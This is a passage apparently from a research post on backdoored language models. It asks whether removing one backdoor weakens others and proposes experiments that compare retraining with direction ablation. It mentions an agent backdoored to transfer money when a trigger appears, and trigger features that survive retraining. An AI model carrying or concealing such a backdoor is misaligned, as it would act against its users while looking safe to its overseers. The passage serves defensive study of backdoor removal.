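Their main experiments also don't include a run that continues training a backdoored agent only on ordinary tasks, so some of the transfer could be forgetting caused by the extra training. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* has a control that helps rule this out for its own models.

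Even successful retraining may leave part of a backdoor in place. In one agent that no longer transferred money when the trigger appeared, the Jacobian lens still showed words related to the trigger in the middle layers. The researchers also trained an agent that announced a trigger every time and then refused the malicious action. Recognising a trigger and acting on it are therefore separable steps, so two backdoors could share one but not the other.

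### A common mechanism or similar training

These results have two main possible explanations. Language models may handle most backdoors through a common mechanism, so damaging it to remove one backdoor also weakens others. Alternatively, the backdoors may overlap because researchers gave them similar triggers or payloads, or trained them in the same way.

Backdoors probably don't all share one mechanism, given the exceptions for fixed sentences, weight editing and inductive backdoors. It is more plausible that some of them do. The best evidence is feature 25828, which affects backdoors with opposite payloads, though their training was similar. Similar payloads could explain why the French and German backdoors weaken together. They might also explain the link with letter case, since language and case payloads both change a text's form rather than its subject.

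A researcher could test the explanations against each other by planting pairs of backdoors in the same base model and varying how much the two backdoors in a pair have in common. The table shows how much removing one backdoor should weaken the other under each explanation.

| Trigger form | Payload | Training data and method | If the mechanism is common | If the overlap comes from similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
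| Similar | Similar | Same | A lot | A lot |
| Different | Similar | Same | A lot | Less, if trigger form matters |
| Similar | Different | Same | A lot | Less, if payload matters |
| Different | Different | Same | A lot | Some, if training matters |
| Different | Different | Different | A lot | Little or none |

The last row is the most important. One backdoor might be a three-word phrase that switches the language, planted during pre-training, and the other might be a topic that triggers bad advice, planted later with LoRA and unrelated data. Each row would need several pairs of backdoors, because some payloads are harder to suppress than others regardless of mechanism.

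Removing each backdoor in two ways, by retraining the model to ignore the trigger and by ablating the backdoor's direction, would help explain any effect on the other backdoor. If only retraining weakened the other backdoor, the model might have learned to ignore unusual inputs in general. If ablation weakened it too, both backdoors would depend on something that ablating a direction removes.

A harmless conditional behaviour, such as using metric units whenever the prompt mentions Europe, would also be a useful test case. If ablating a backdoor's direction also disrupted this behaviour, the part the backdoors share would belong to conditional behaviour in general, and removing it could damage behaviours the developer trained on purpose.

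The eight backdoors from *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* would be a convenient place to start. A researcher could compute a direction for each one on Llama-3.1-8B, ablate the directions one at a time, and measure the ASR of all eight triggers after each ablation. Comparing the results with those from retraining would show whether ablating the German direction also suppresses the French backdoor, and whether the fixed-sentence backdoors survive ablation as they did retraining.
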